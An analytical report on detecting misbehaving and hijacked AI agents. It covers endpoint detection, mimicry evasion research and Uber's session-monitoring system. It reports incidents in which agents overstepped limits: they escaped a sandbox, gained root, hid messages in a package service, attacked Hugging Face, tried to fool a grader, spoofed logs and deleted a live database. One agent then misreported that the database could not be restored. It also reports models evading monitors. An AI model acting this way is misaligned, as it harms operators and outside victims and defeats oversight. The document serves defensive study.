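OpenAI discovered this 12 days after its agents regained internet access and nine days after they first took data from a Hugging Face machine.

### What sensors on OpenAI's machines could have shown

OpenAI does not say what kind of tool raised the alerts of 27 June and 19 July. A port sweep usually appears in network records, and identity-related calls usually appear in the logs of a cloud or login service, so neither alert was clearly an endpoint detection. OpenAI has since begun adding sensors on the host machines to detect unusual workloads and attempts to gain higher privileges. That suggests its earlier coverage of those machines was thin, though OpenAI doesn't describe that coverage.

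The agents did things that host sensors could have detected. On 9 July, two agents separately gained root access to the virtual machine around their sandbox. A working agent has no need to do that, even in a hacking test, because its assigned target is elsewhere. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to gain root on another machine. EDR vendors write detection rules for both kinds of event.

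Much of the activity would have looked ordinary to a sensor in the sandbox. OpenAI had given many agents the same Artifactory credential so that they could fetch packages, and the agents used it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. On the later board, agents wrote messages as folder names. Activity on both boards would have looked like a program contacting the package service it was allowed to contact. Much of the internet traffic would have looked the same, because Artifactory fetched outside pages for the agents.

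To distinguish a message from a package request, defenders would have needed Artifactory's own logs and someone who thought to read the folder names. An endpoint rule that fires on an action like this would also fire on every agent that installs a package.

### What Hugging Face saw

From Hugging Face's side, the same agents were ordinary intruders, with no legitimate user and no approved task there.

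Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits detection to a system that uses a language model to sort through security telemetry. The system flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals, none of them decisive alone. When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had attacked it or which model they used.

A longer timeline followed on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of security produced alerts during the attack, including analysis of running programs and the system that collects logs from across the company. But nothing raised the severity of those alerts as it should have, so nobody connected them while the attack was under way.

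The two accounts are compatible if the triage system made the connection late. Hugging Face doesn't say exactly when that happened, but some alerts probably sat unread over the weekend. The agents first got data out of a Hugging Face machine early on Saturday 11 July and ran their first command on one that afternoon. Their last recorded action was on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. Afterwards, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

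Even so, Hugging Face ended the intrusion about two and a half days after the first data theft, and a week before OpenAI knew an intrusion had occurred.

### Which steps an endpoint rule could have caught

The agents first succeeded at Hugging Face by uploading a dataset that made one of the company's machines read its local settings, including passwords, and return them. This required no malicious program, and a machine that processes datasets opens files constantly, so only the choice of file was unusual. Later the same day, agents got dataset-processing machines to run commands, created a container with unusually high privileges, gained root on the machine hosting it, and connected a compromised machine to the company's private network.

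These later steps are familiar from human intrusions. In a post written after the incident, Elastic matches the stages of the attack to detection rules it already offers and says those rules cover this type of behaviour. This is plausible, but Elastic knew what had happened when it chose the rules, and it sells them. Hugging Face's own sensors also produced signals, but the company had no reason to treat them as urgent, and more rules would not necessarily have given it one.

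The attack was less visible than its size suggests, partly because the agents used stolen but valid credentials for some of the most important steps. One of these credentials had administrator rights across several clusters of machines because of an old configuration error. The agents also sent instructions and results through public services, including Hugging Face's own dataset pages. As noze points out, a rule based on a destination's reputation would not have flagged this traffic, because those sites have excellent reputations.

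The agents were also less destructive than an intruder might be. Most of their actions failed, and according to a Hugging Face employee cited in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the agent made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. A rule triggered by deleted machines or files would not have fired. Many failed attempts leave traces, which could help a defender but also add to what somebody has to read.

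### How much of the record came from endpoints

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, 44% of them on 11 July. Most of the reconstruction started from the agents' own logs, according to a summary of the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents had operated from a poorly secured testing service run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face recovered logs from that service while stopping the intrusion, then matched them with records from its own platform. A victim who couldn't get the agents' logs would have known much less.

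The agents had also disguised some of the data they moved. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that analysts found after decoding the traffic. The logs existed during the attack, but a rule that searched them for passwords would have missed most of the stolen ones.

Hugging Face used AI to read the logs and finished in hours what it says would normally take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work. Investigators have to submit an attacker's commands to have them explained, so the safeguards could not distinguish their requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

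The organisations still disagree about the agents' goal. Hugging Face inferred from the logs that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI describes the goal similarly. METR's researchers, who also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Either goal could lead an agent to read the same files.

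Some details of the agents' actions are uncertain too. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were spoofed in places, always on a small scale, so that an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. METR and OpenAI may be describing different copies of the record. METR did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident, so the dates of OpenAI's alerts rest on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI had CrowdStrike and other advisers check parts of that account.

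### Agents that took assignments from other agents

The attack on Hugging Face counts as overstepping because no outsider steered it. But for an individual agent, the difference from hijacking could be small. Many agents started on their own tasks, came across the message board, and then worked on something another agent had proposed. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

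This resembles prompt injection, because text from a shared service drew an agent away from what its user had asked. OpenAI lists such messages among the causes of the incident. But METR describes agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

After a hijacking, a SOC would remove the source of the messages. OpenAI did this on 5 July by taking the first board offline, but agents had built another by 8 July.

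### A database that the agent was allowed to change

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

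The agent was working on that database because Lemkin had asked it to build the application. Nobody had hijacked the agent, and it needed no stolen password or software flaw. Lemkin's instruction to stop making changes existed only in the conversation, and the database kept accepting the agent's commands.

Lemkin noticed the loss himself. An endpoint product on his laptop would have recorded little more than a browser connected to Replit, because the agent and the database ran on Replit's servers. Even a sensor on those servers would have recorded a familiar program using its usual database connection. The database's log could show the deletion, but developers also delete and rebuild databases on purpose, especially while still writing the application.

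Limiting the agent's permissions would have worked better here than an alert. If the agent had been able to reach only a test copy, the same command would have done little harm, and nobody would have had to judge whether Lemkin wanted it.

### Where a rule could fire

Both the hijackings and the oversteps include some actions that hardly any working agent would take and others that look entirely normal, so the type of incident doesn't reliably indicate whether an endpoint could detect it. The assessments below are inferences from what endpoint sensors record, and nobody has tested these inferences on the incidents themselves.

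| Action | Incident | Could an endpoint rule fire? |
|---|---|---|
| A package's installation script starts a coding agent | Nx | Yes, because of the unusual parent process |
| Somebody's terminal start-up script gains a shutdown line | Nx | Yes |
| GitHub's own tool uploads stolen data to GitHub | Nx | Only with many false alarms |
| An agent deletes a user's local files | Amazon Q, intended only | Probably, once it has deleted many |
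| An agent deletes cloud resources | Amazon Q, intended only | Unlikely on the laptop |
| An agent gains root on the machine outside its sandbox | OpenAI | Yes |
| Agents leave messages in a package service with a credential they were given | OpenAI | No |
| A machine that processes datasets starts running an outsider's commands | Hugging Face | Yes |
| An agent deletes a live database that it was helping to build | Replit | No |

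The detection rules that could fire depend on something crossing a boundary on the machine, such as by leaving a sandbox or changing a start-up file. They would fire whether the agent was hijacked or overstepping. The alerts in the Nx case would have led to a malicious package, while those at OpenAI led to an evaluation the company was running.

In the cases where the rules fail, the agent was using access that somebody had given it, or access that looked the same. Agents at OpenAI were allowed to contact the package service, and Replit's agent was allowed to change the database. The evidence was in a service's own logs or in the conversation with the user, outside endpoint telemetry.

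Someone also has to take an alert seriously. OpenAI's staff received one on 27 June, found the agents responsible, and let them continue. Hugging Face's systems produced signals, but nothing marked them as urgent. Both companies had detected the activity, in the narrow sense of producing a signal, before they responded to it effectively.

### Too few cases for a rate

We can learn almost nothing from these incidents about how often endpoint detection catches a misbehaving agent. The Amazon Q code did nothing that a product could have caught, and no product on Lemkin's laptop could have reached his database. Endpoint products didn't raise the first alarm in the other two, Nx and the OpenAI intrusion, but even if they did so in half of all such incidents, they would miss two in a row a quarter of the time.

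Both hijackings were also unusual because attackers tampered with software and used it to call, or try to call, an agent on the developer's machine. Neither was a prompt injection through material the agent read during its normal work. An agent hijacked that way would have its usual parent process, so defenders would lack the best clue from the Nx case.

Publicity also skews the sample. The public heard about Nx because stolen data appeared on GitHub, and about the Hugging Face intrusion because the victim published a notice. A company has little reason to write a post-mortem when an endpoint product stops a hijacked agent on one laptop. If an agent copies a password to a familiar service, the copying may go unnoticed. Intezer's study, which found no confirmed compromise by an organisation's own agent, could have missed both kinds of case.

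## How well does behavioural detection hold up against evasion?

Behavioural detection holds up poorly against an attacker who knows the detector and tailors an attack to it, but does better against familiar methods. In MITRE's 2022 tests, more than half of the commercial EDR products blocked each of nine staged attacks, but fewer blocked those that resembled an administrator's work.

### Mimicry, from system calls to provenance graphs

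A mimicry attack evades a detector by imitating behaviour the detector treats as normal. The idea comes from early research on system calls. In the 1990s Stephanie Forrest and colleagues built a detector that learned which short sequences of calls a program normally makes and flagged unfamiliar ones. Wagner and Soto later showed that an attacker could assemble a harmful sequence entirely from short stretches that looked harmless. The detector missed the attack because it never examined the full sequence, which was new.

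Their work raised the question of whether malicious acts differ inherently from regular activity. *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) examined the same question for detectors that learn what normal provenance graphs look like. On public datasets, its mimicry attacks evaded these detectors every time without changing what the underlying attack did. The approach also worked in live attacks.

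*R-CAID* (Goyal, Wang and Bates, 2024) explains why provenance graphs had not solved the problem of evasion. The graphs are too large for a model to handle at once, so most detectors summarise them from small neighbourhoods, each consisting of a process and whatever lies a few steps away. An attacker who controls a process can influence its neighbourhood, while the event that let the attacker in may be too far away to be included.

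Mimicry leaves the records accurate but causes the detector to misjudge them, unlike tampering, in which an attacker deletes or falsifies records. Rules written by experts have this weakness too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of intrusion detection on individual machines, cites an analysis in which small changes to attacks defeated many public detection rules. *SoK* concludes that neither learned nor rule-based detection was robust by construction in the settings researchers had evaluated.

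### Living off the land makes mimicry ordinary

Wagner and Soto's attacker had to design an attack around a particular detector. An intruder who lives off the land, using tools already on the machine, avoids much of that work. Administrators use the same tools every day, so the intruder's commands may look normal from the start, even if the intruder knows nothing about the detector. Oesch and Hutchins (2025), in *Living Off the LLM*, note that companies typically include these tools on their lists of permitted programs.

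The text of a command can still help detectors identify malicious ones. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes a model that caught 81.8% of malicious Windows commands with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless ones. A standard language model caught 69.7% at the same false alarm rate. The researchers have not tested their model on a large company's telemetry. That false alarm rate could also be too high for agents. A company running 10,000 agent sessions a day with 200 commands each would get about 2,000 false alarms a day, even if agents' commands looked no more unusual than people's.

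### Eleven commercial products against four attacks

In *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems*, Karantzas and Patsakis (2021) tested eleven leading EDR products against four attacks, each of which began with something a victim might open after a phishing email. They tried to keep any alerts low in severity, because a busy SOC may never read minor ones. They concluded that the products "fail to prevent and log the bulk of the attacks". Some products recorded fragments of an attack without raising an alert, which is less serious than recording nothing because an analyst can still search the telemetry later.

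The study shows that a skilled attacker could get past leading products, but not how often those products catch ordinary intrusions. The researchers designed all four attacks to be stealthy and tested each product without the firewalls and other defences that a company would normally have. They also warn readers not to choose a product based on the results.

Vendors have had five years to improve since then, and the newer figures conflict. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 products passed its test. Picus Security's *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026), based on more than 338 million simulated attacks, reports that prevention had improved overall but defences blocked only 37% of what an attacker did after breaking in. Picus sells attack simulations, so it benefits from a low figure.

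### What MITRE's tests measured

MITRE re-enacts the attacks of known groups against many products and publishes what each product did at every step. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed the four rounds from 2018 to 2022, which covered 37 vendors and about 16,400 detections.

The products improved over time. On average, they raised alerts on 69.8% of the attack steps they could see in the 2020 round and 85.5% in the 2022 round. In 2022, three-quarters of the products could see more than 80% of the attack steps.

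Blocking was less consistent, and the share of products that stopped the attack ranged from 52.9% to 95.5% across nine tests. The lowest figure came from the only test on Linux. The next lowest, 54.5% (12 of 22 products), came from a test with just two steps, both of which copied system information much as an administrator might.

Products often recorded an action without flagging it as malicious. They recorded 95.2% of the steps that collected email but raised alerts for only 37.5% of those, because ordinary users collect email too. Shen and colleagues found that products performed poorly against living-off-the-land attacks in every round.

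They also checked a vendor's advertising against the data. CrowdStrike claimed to have detected all 20 steps of the 2020 test. Those steps contained 174 smaller ones, of which CrowdStrike's product missed 22 and raised no alert for another 88. A missing alert isn't always a fault, since nobody could use a product that raised an alert for everything. But MITRE published no false-alarm figures for these four rounds, so a product that did raise an alert for everything would have scored perfectly.

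MITRE has since added harmless activity to its tests. CyberScoop reported that some of the 19 vendors in the 2024 round had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. CrowdStrike advertises a 100% result for the 2025 round and says its product flagged none of the harmless activity in one test.

SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* reports that only eleven vendors took part in the 2025 evaluation and that Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne withdrew. After the previous round, Forrester analyst Allie Mellen had warned that vendors who claim 100% may be showing only favourable results or using settings no real customer would use. Poireault's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined a new British testing programme run by SE Labs. As vendors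 move between tests, it becomes harder to tell whether their products are improving.

### Tying each process to its root causes

Goyal, Wang and Bates designed R-CAID to make mimicry harder. It finds the root causes of each process, such as the outside address where a chain of events began, and links them directly to the process, however many steps separate them. An attacker can make a process's surroundings look ordinary but can't change how the intrusion started. In one of their examples, an attack makes the Firefox browser a root cause of a remote-login service, which would be odd on a healthy machine.

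R-CAID learns from harmless activity and scores how unusual each process is. The researchers tested it against an adversary who knew the model, its training data and the test data. This adversary could add activity to the graph without showing that a real machine could produce it. The table gives the chance that a detector rated a random malicious process as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 50%.

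| Dataset and attacker | R-CAID | Same type of model without root causes |
|---|---|---|
| Theia, ordinary attacker | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Theia, all-knowing attacker | 94.1% | 82.0% |
| Trace, ordinary attacker | 99.0% | 64.5% |
| Trace, all-knowing attacker | 66.0% | 54.1% |

Using root causes kept R-CAID ahead of the simpler model throughout, but on Trace its score fell by a third, twice the simpler model's percentage drop. It could still find just over half of the malicious processes there without a false alarm. On Theia it could find all the malicious processes, but only by also flagging 10% of harmless ones. At that rate, a machine that starts 5,000 processes a day would raise about 500 false alerts.

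Later work casts doubt on the high scores against ordinary attackers. Liu, Inam and colleagues (2025) examined R-CAID and three other detectors on public datasets in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs*. They found that both harmless and malicious behaviour are too easy to recognise in these datasets, because the background activity is artificial and the attacks are conspicuous. Goyal and Bates co-wrote the paper, so they are partly criticising their own earlier evidence.

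In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) ran a third party's version of the detector R-CAID on three machines, including Theia. They scored it from zero to one, with higher scores for finding every attack with few false alarms. R-CAID averaged 0.10 on one machine and 0.00 on the other two. On Theia, an analyst starting with the most suspicious items would have had to read an average of 1,570 to find every attack.

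These results don't directly refute the 99.9%. The third party's version left out 25 of Theia's 118 malicious items, and Goyal and colleagues used a much broader definition of malicious, which included everything that followed from the break-in. A detector can also rank nearly all harmless items below the attacks and still place hundreds above them if there are hundreds of thousands of harmless items. Other detectors also did poorly. In the main comparison, the only one that averaged above 0.42 on any machine had used information about the attacks.

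Several newer detectors have withstood mimicry tests drawn from published attacks. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports stable detection with a model that learns how each identified program behaves, so that behaviour borrowed from another program looks out of place. In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026), mimicry lowered the detector's score modestly but did not hide the attacks. *Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (2024) found that mimicry had no effect on a detector that uses rules instead of looking for anomalies. However, the attacks in these tests were developed against older detectors, and an attacker who had studied the new ones might do better.

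### The wider the normal range, the less a detector can exclude

None of these mimicry studies tested agents, so the following is an inference. An attacker can evade a detector if any behaviour the detector accepts as normal would also achieve the attacker's aim. Widening the range of behaviour accepted as normal can create such overlaps but never remove them.

N is small for a backup program, which reads certain folders and sends copies to one server, so almost any password theft would fall outside it. For a coding agent, N includes reading credentials, writing and running new scripts, installing packages and contacting unfamiliar sites. An outsider who hijacks the agent may need only these actions, so the hijacked agent could behave just like a working one without deliberately mimicking it.

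A narrow definition of normal doesn't work well for agents either. STIDE works on the same principle as Forrest's detector, and when Chen and colleagues tried it on an agent, it flagged nearly every ordinary run, even though they had collected 176 ordinary runs to train their detectors. Defenders could reduce these false alarms by accepting more sequences as normal, but an attacker could then use those sequences without being flagged.

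Defenders could instead define normal behaviour separately for each kind of work. Chen and colleagues tried this with a statistical model, using separate profiles for coding, research, operations and general assistance. Compared with a single profile for all work, this reduced false alarms from 10 to 7 in 60 ordinary runs and caught one more attack. The gain is small, and a profile goes out of date when an agent gets new tools. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that detectors lost little accuracy on unfamiliar tasks but more on unfamiliar tools.

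Root causes would probably help less with agents, too. On Theia, R-CAID could connect a suspicious shell to an outside address. A coding agent often reads web pages and then starts shells, so its shells would normally have an outside address among their root causes.

A detector can still treat a few actions as off-limits, such as gaining root on the machine outside the agent's sandbox. An outsider who steers an agent through hidden text also has less precise control than an intruder who types commands directly, which makes it harder to mimic normal behaviour closely.

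### What evasion costs an attacker

Few intruders know as much as R-CAID's adversary did, and even with that knowledge, the researchers' software took one and a half to two hours to compute each change to an attack. A defender also needs to notice only one step of an attack. Goyal and colleagues compared R-CAID with Carbon Black's rules on ten attacks against two Windows machines. The rules flagged at most 22% of the malicious processes. They caught at least one in every attack, but only at a setting that also flagged about 36% of harmless processes.

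MITRE's tests also support layered detection. In those tests, 21 of 22 products blocked each of the two longer attacks that Shen and colleagues studied closely, though some did so late. In several tests where MITRE had split one connected attack into short, separate pieces, fewer products succeeded.

A longer attack gives a detector more chances to catch it, but a longer harmless session also gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. A detector with an independent 20% chance of catching each of ten steps would catch 89% of attacks. With an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each of ten harmless steps, it would also flag nearly 10% of harmless sessions. The steps of a real attack aren't independent, because a method that avoids one alert may avoid the others.

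Skilled attackers can succeed even when defenders detect them. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes exercises in which the American cybersecurity agency CISA staged attacks on two organisations. One organisation's security operations centre detected and contained the initial intrusion, while the other's detected nothing. The attackers eventually gained domain-level control at both, which covers a network's accounts and machines.

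Hijacking an agent may give defenders fewer chances to detect it than these intrusions did, because an attacker can steal a token in as few as two actions, reading it and sending it. AI is also reducing the effort an attack takes. Britain's AI Security Institute says two OpenAI models compromised a hardened simulated company network on their own, although nobody had planted a way in (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Breaking into a network doesn't require going unnoticed, but the work of evasion will deter fewer attackers if a model can do it.

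## Does recording prompts and reasoning help?

Recording prompts and reasoning helps because it lets a detector compare what an agent did with what its user asked. The fullest evidence comes from *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes Uber's monitoring system. In a benchmark, the system caught two-thirds of the attacks with no false alarms, but in daily use about half of the alerts it sent to analysts were false.

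### Comparing the action with the request

The session record often contains evidence of authorisation that endpoint telemetry lacks. For the agent that was asked to fix failing tests and edited /etc/rc.local, the record would include the request, any file it read that contained a hidden instruction, and the edit that followed. If the agent had read no such instruction and had just discovered that the database was down, it would be more likely to have overstepped its task than to have been hijacked.

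In a similar example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of a support ticket, and the agent reads the user's login keys and contacts an outside address. Agents often have good reason to do both, but not when summarising a ticket.

A detector that reads the whole record also reads any hostile text in it, which might mislead the detector as well as the agent. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) describes a defence that first works out what is allowed, using only the user's prompt and the list of available tools, and then looks at what the agent did.

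### How Uber's system reviews a session

ADR (Agentic AI Detection and Response) monitors agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. A session goes through up to four stages.

1. **Collection.** Once an hour, a sensor on the employee's machine reads the logs that agents such as Cursor and Claude Code keep there. From scattered entries it rebuilds each session, with the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and their results. It also notes which tool servers and software packages are installed. Each run takes about 0.2 seconds.
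2. **Screening.** A language model checks every session for warning signs, such as phrases typical of prompt injection, requests that involve passwords, or risky combinations of harmless steps. It is meant to close only the sessions that are clearly harmless.
3. **Review.** A second model investigates the rest. It can read a tool's source code to find out what the tool really does, look up known attack techniques, and check the company's policies. It chooses which of these to consult in each case.
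4. **Human judgement.** Analysts examine the sessions that the software escalates.

In the published tests, GPT-4o did the screening and Claude Sonnet 4 did the review. Both are now old models, and newer ones might do better.

Uber could instead have intercepted the traffic between agents, models and tools at a network gateway. Li and colleagues say a gateway is easier to build but requires changes to the agents' software and misses context such as installed packages.

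Before deployment, Uber also ran a program called the Explorer, which generated variants of known attacks in a sandbox and added the hard-to-detect ones to the threat information. Uber's *ADR* repository contains the sensor, the benchmark and the detector, but not the Explorer. Outsiders can therefore rerun the benchmark but can't check the results from Uber's own machines.

### Twenty-eight attacks out of 42

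The benchmark, ADR-Bench, has 302 tasks that together use 133 MCP servers and average 28.5 tool calls each. In 42 of the tasks, something malicious or contrary to company policy happens. Li and colleagues compared ADR with three other detectors on this benchmark and on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection.

| Detector | ADR-Bench: attacks caught, of 42 | ADR-Bench: false alarms, of 260 | AgentDojo: attacks caught, of 38 | AgentDojo: false alarms, of 55 |
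|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

ALRPHFS compares an agent's behaviour with 301 known attack patterns and passes unclear cases to a language model. GuardAgent checks behaviour against a set of security policies. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a classifier for prompts with fixed rules. On ADR-Bench, LlamaFirewall flagged 19% of the attacks and 15% of the harmless tasks, so it was little better than guessing.

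ADR had an advantage on ADR-Bench. The same team built both, and the threat information ADR uses follows the list of attack techniques the benchmark covers. The team also had to adapt the other three detectors to the test. AgentDojo is a fairer comparison because other researchers built it. ADR still came first there, but ALRPHFS raised no more false alarms than ADR and missed only six attacks.

ADR's results on its own benchmark varied widely with the attacker's aim.

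| Attacker's aim | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Getting in and running code | 13 of 19 |
| Abusing permissions | 1 of 5 |
| Getting around security controls | 5 of 5 |
| Corrupting data or the agent's reasoning | 5 of 9 |
| Disrupting operations | 4 of 4 |

ADR did worst on permission abuse, catching it in only one of five tasks. This tactic is the closest to the problem that endpoint detection can't solve, because it includes an agent using access it really has for something outside its legitimate scope. Comparing the agent's actions with the user's request ought to expose that. Five tasks are too few to estimate a detection rate, but this result gives no sign that ADR can catch such abuse reliably.

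### Which parts of the detector mattered

Li and colleagues reran the benchmark four times, each time with one part of the detector removed. They published scores instead of counts, but the counts below reproduce those scores. The counts match only if some runs covered 40 or 41 attacks instead of 42, perhaps because a few tasks failed.

| Version of ADR | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
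| Complete | 28 of 42 | 0 |
| Without the first screening | 33 of 41 | 2 |
| Without tools' source code | 24 of 42 | 5 |
| Without threat information | 24 of 41 | 2 |
| Without company policies | 27 of 40 | 0 |

The screening seems to close about five sessions that the slower review would have recognised as attacks, even though its designers wanted it to err on the side of passing sessions on. But it also prevents two false alarms and cuts the system's cost from 3.1 to 2.4 cents per task. Uber's current volume is more than 200,000 sessions a day from 30,000 machines, according to a conference talk also titled *ADR* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026). At that volume and the benchmark's prices, ADR would cost about $4,800 a day, compared with about $6,200 without the screening.

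Reading the tools' source code helped most. Company policies made almost no difference, and Li and colleagues suggest that most attacks in the benchmark break obvious security rules anyway. If so, the benchmark is a weak test of cases where an action is normal in general but wrong for the task, which are the cases that most need a session record.

All four versions included both the prompts and the reasoning, so the benchmark shows how well a detector can do with session records, but not how much those records help.

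### No false alarms in 260 tasks

If a detector has a false-positive rate f, the probability that it raises no false alarms on 260 independent harmless tasks is (1 − f)^260. This probability falls to 5% when f is about 1.2%, so the benchmark result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any false-positive rate up to about 1.2%.

A false-alarm rate at that limit would produce about 115 false alarms a day at 10,000 daily sessions, the volume Li and colleagues report, and about 2,300 at 200,000. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of the alerts would be real. The true rate could be far lower, but 260 tasks are too few to establish that. The three false alarms in AgentDojo's 55 harmless tasks (5.5%) give some reason to doubt it.

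The 1.2% limit also holds only if the 260 tasks resemble the work people do at Uber. GPT-4 wrote some of them as variations on existing tasks, which probably made them tidier and more alike than real sessions.

The share of attacks caught is also uncertain, because with only 42 attacks and 28 caught, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly four-fifths.

### Half of the alerts at Uber were false

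When Li and colleagues wrote their paper, Uber had run ADR for more than ten months and the system had reached over 7,200 machines. Of the alerts analysts received, they labelled 34% true, 17% true but not malicious, and 49% false. Li and colleagues don't report the number of alerts or how many attacks the system missed, so these shares give its precision but not its false-positive rate or recall.

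Part of the gap between the benchmark and the deployment arises because attacks are rarer in real use. They made up 14% of the benchmark's tasks but must be a tiny share of Uber's sessions, which lowers precision. Real work is also messier than the benchmark. According to Li and colleagues, most of the false alerts came from sessions with a lot of context, such as an agent analysing a large codebase.

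The labels differ as well. Each benchmark task has a fixed answer, whereas the system at Uber deliberately escalates complicated sessions it can't resolve. Li and colleagues argue that many of these escalations are not false positives in the benchmark's sense, because analysts later resolve them as harmless. That is a reasonable description of the software, but an analyst spends the same time on an alert whether or not it counts as a false positive.

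The 17% that were true but not malicious came mainly from Uber's security testers, who attack the company's systems as part of their job. In these sessions the user had asked for an attack, so comparing the agent's actions with the request would find no mismatch. A detector would need the user's identity to tell these sessions from malicious ones.

A precision of 34% is far higher than the 1% or 2% common for endpoint alerts, but the two figures are based on different things. The most common true alerts at Uber were for passwords and keys shared outside the company by mistake. Intezer would have classed most of these as unsafe use (5.8% of its AI-related alerts) rather than as attacks. ADR's alerts had also been through automated screening before they were counted, while Intezer counted every alert.

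### Few hijackings to find

Uber's deployment provides little evidence about hijacked agents, because ADR found hardly any. Hu and colleagues call prompt injection "surprisingly rare in production", which they attribute to model makers' investment in defences, and they recommend no action on it for now. ADR may also have missed some hijackings, since it missed a third of the attacks in its own benchmark.

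The evidence on hijacking comes instead from staged attacks. In one, Uber recreated a published case in which instructions hidden in a support ticket led Cursor to read local settings and send passwords to an outsider. ADR flagged the injected text, the reading of the passwords and the transfer. It also detected an attack in an internal security competition. Both tests show that the system can track a hijacking through several steps, but Uber staged them and reports no cases where it failed.

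Overstepping was easier to find. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that could not log in because a certificate had expired. It should have asked the user to log in again. Instead it dumped credentials, set off EDR alerts, found login keys and used them to explore remote development machines. The EDR product was right to raise an alert, but its telemetry would have been equally consistent with an intruder. The session record would show that the agent's actions began with an expired certificate.

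A record can also overstate what the user authorised. Hu and colleagues report that some employees approve more than 50 actions in a session, while many others consistently use a permission-bypass mode with no sandbox. If a user was clicking through dozens of approvals, a logged approval is weak evidence that they wanted the action.

### Alerts that come after the leak

The sensor collects records only once an hour, so ADR usually detects an action after it has happened. It found hundreds of serious credential exposures at Uber, but the passwords or keys had often left the company before an alert appeared, and their owners had to replace them. Analysts also received more of these alerts than they could review by hand.

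Uber responded with a script that checks prompts for text resembling a password or key before they reach the agent. The script runs through hooks, a feature that Cursor and Claude Code added in late 2025 to let a company's own scripts inspect or block what passes through the agent. Of the 212 strings it flagged, 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%. Li and colleagues don't report how many credentials it missed.

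This check works because many passwords and keys have a recognisable format. It doesn't use a language model or compare anything with the user's request. Deciding whether an action fits a task is slower, and ADR's full review took about 30 seconds per task in the benchmark. An agent that paused that long before every suspicious action would be tiresome to use, though faster models would shorten the delay.

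### Private data in the records

Session records contain much more private information than endpoint telemetry. According to the documentation for Uber's *ADR Sensor*, each record includes the user's name, the machine's name, the project folder and the whole conversation, along with the arguments and results of tool calls. If an agent opens a file, its contents may end up in the record. Hu and colleagues found that a significant number of sessions at Uber were for personal use, so the security team is collecting employees' private conversations as well as their work.

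Uber keeps the records for 13 months. Only security staff can access them, and automated scanning removes the passwords it finds. Legal and privacy teams reviewed the system before it went into use. These precautions are sensible, but a central store of everything employees and their agents have written and read is still a valuable target for attackers.

The records are also vulnerable on the laptop, because the programs that write the logs normally run under the same account as the agent. A hijacked agent may therefore be able to alter its own record before the next hourly collection. *ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker with full control of a machine can forge or suppress any record made there.

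### When the stated reason is missing or wrong

A session record may contain none of the agent's reasoning. According to Anthropic's API documentation, Claude 5 and later models omit the text of their thinking by default, and developers who ask for it get a summary. McCanna reports in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that Claude Code's logs held an encrypted signature but no reasoning text. A sensor that reads those logs can still collect the prompts and tool calls and compare the request with the action, but it can't collect the agent's explanation of how one led to the other.

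Even when an agent's reasoning is available, it may not reflect what caused the action. Researchers can test this by giving a model a hint that changes its answer and checking whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models. The problem may be growing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instruct it to.

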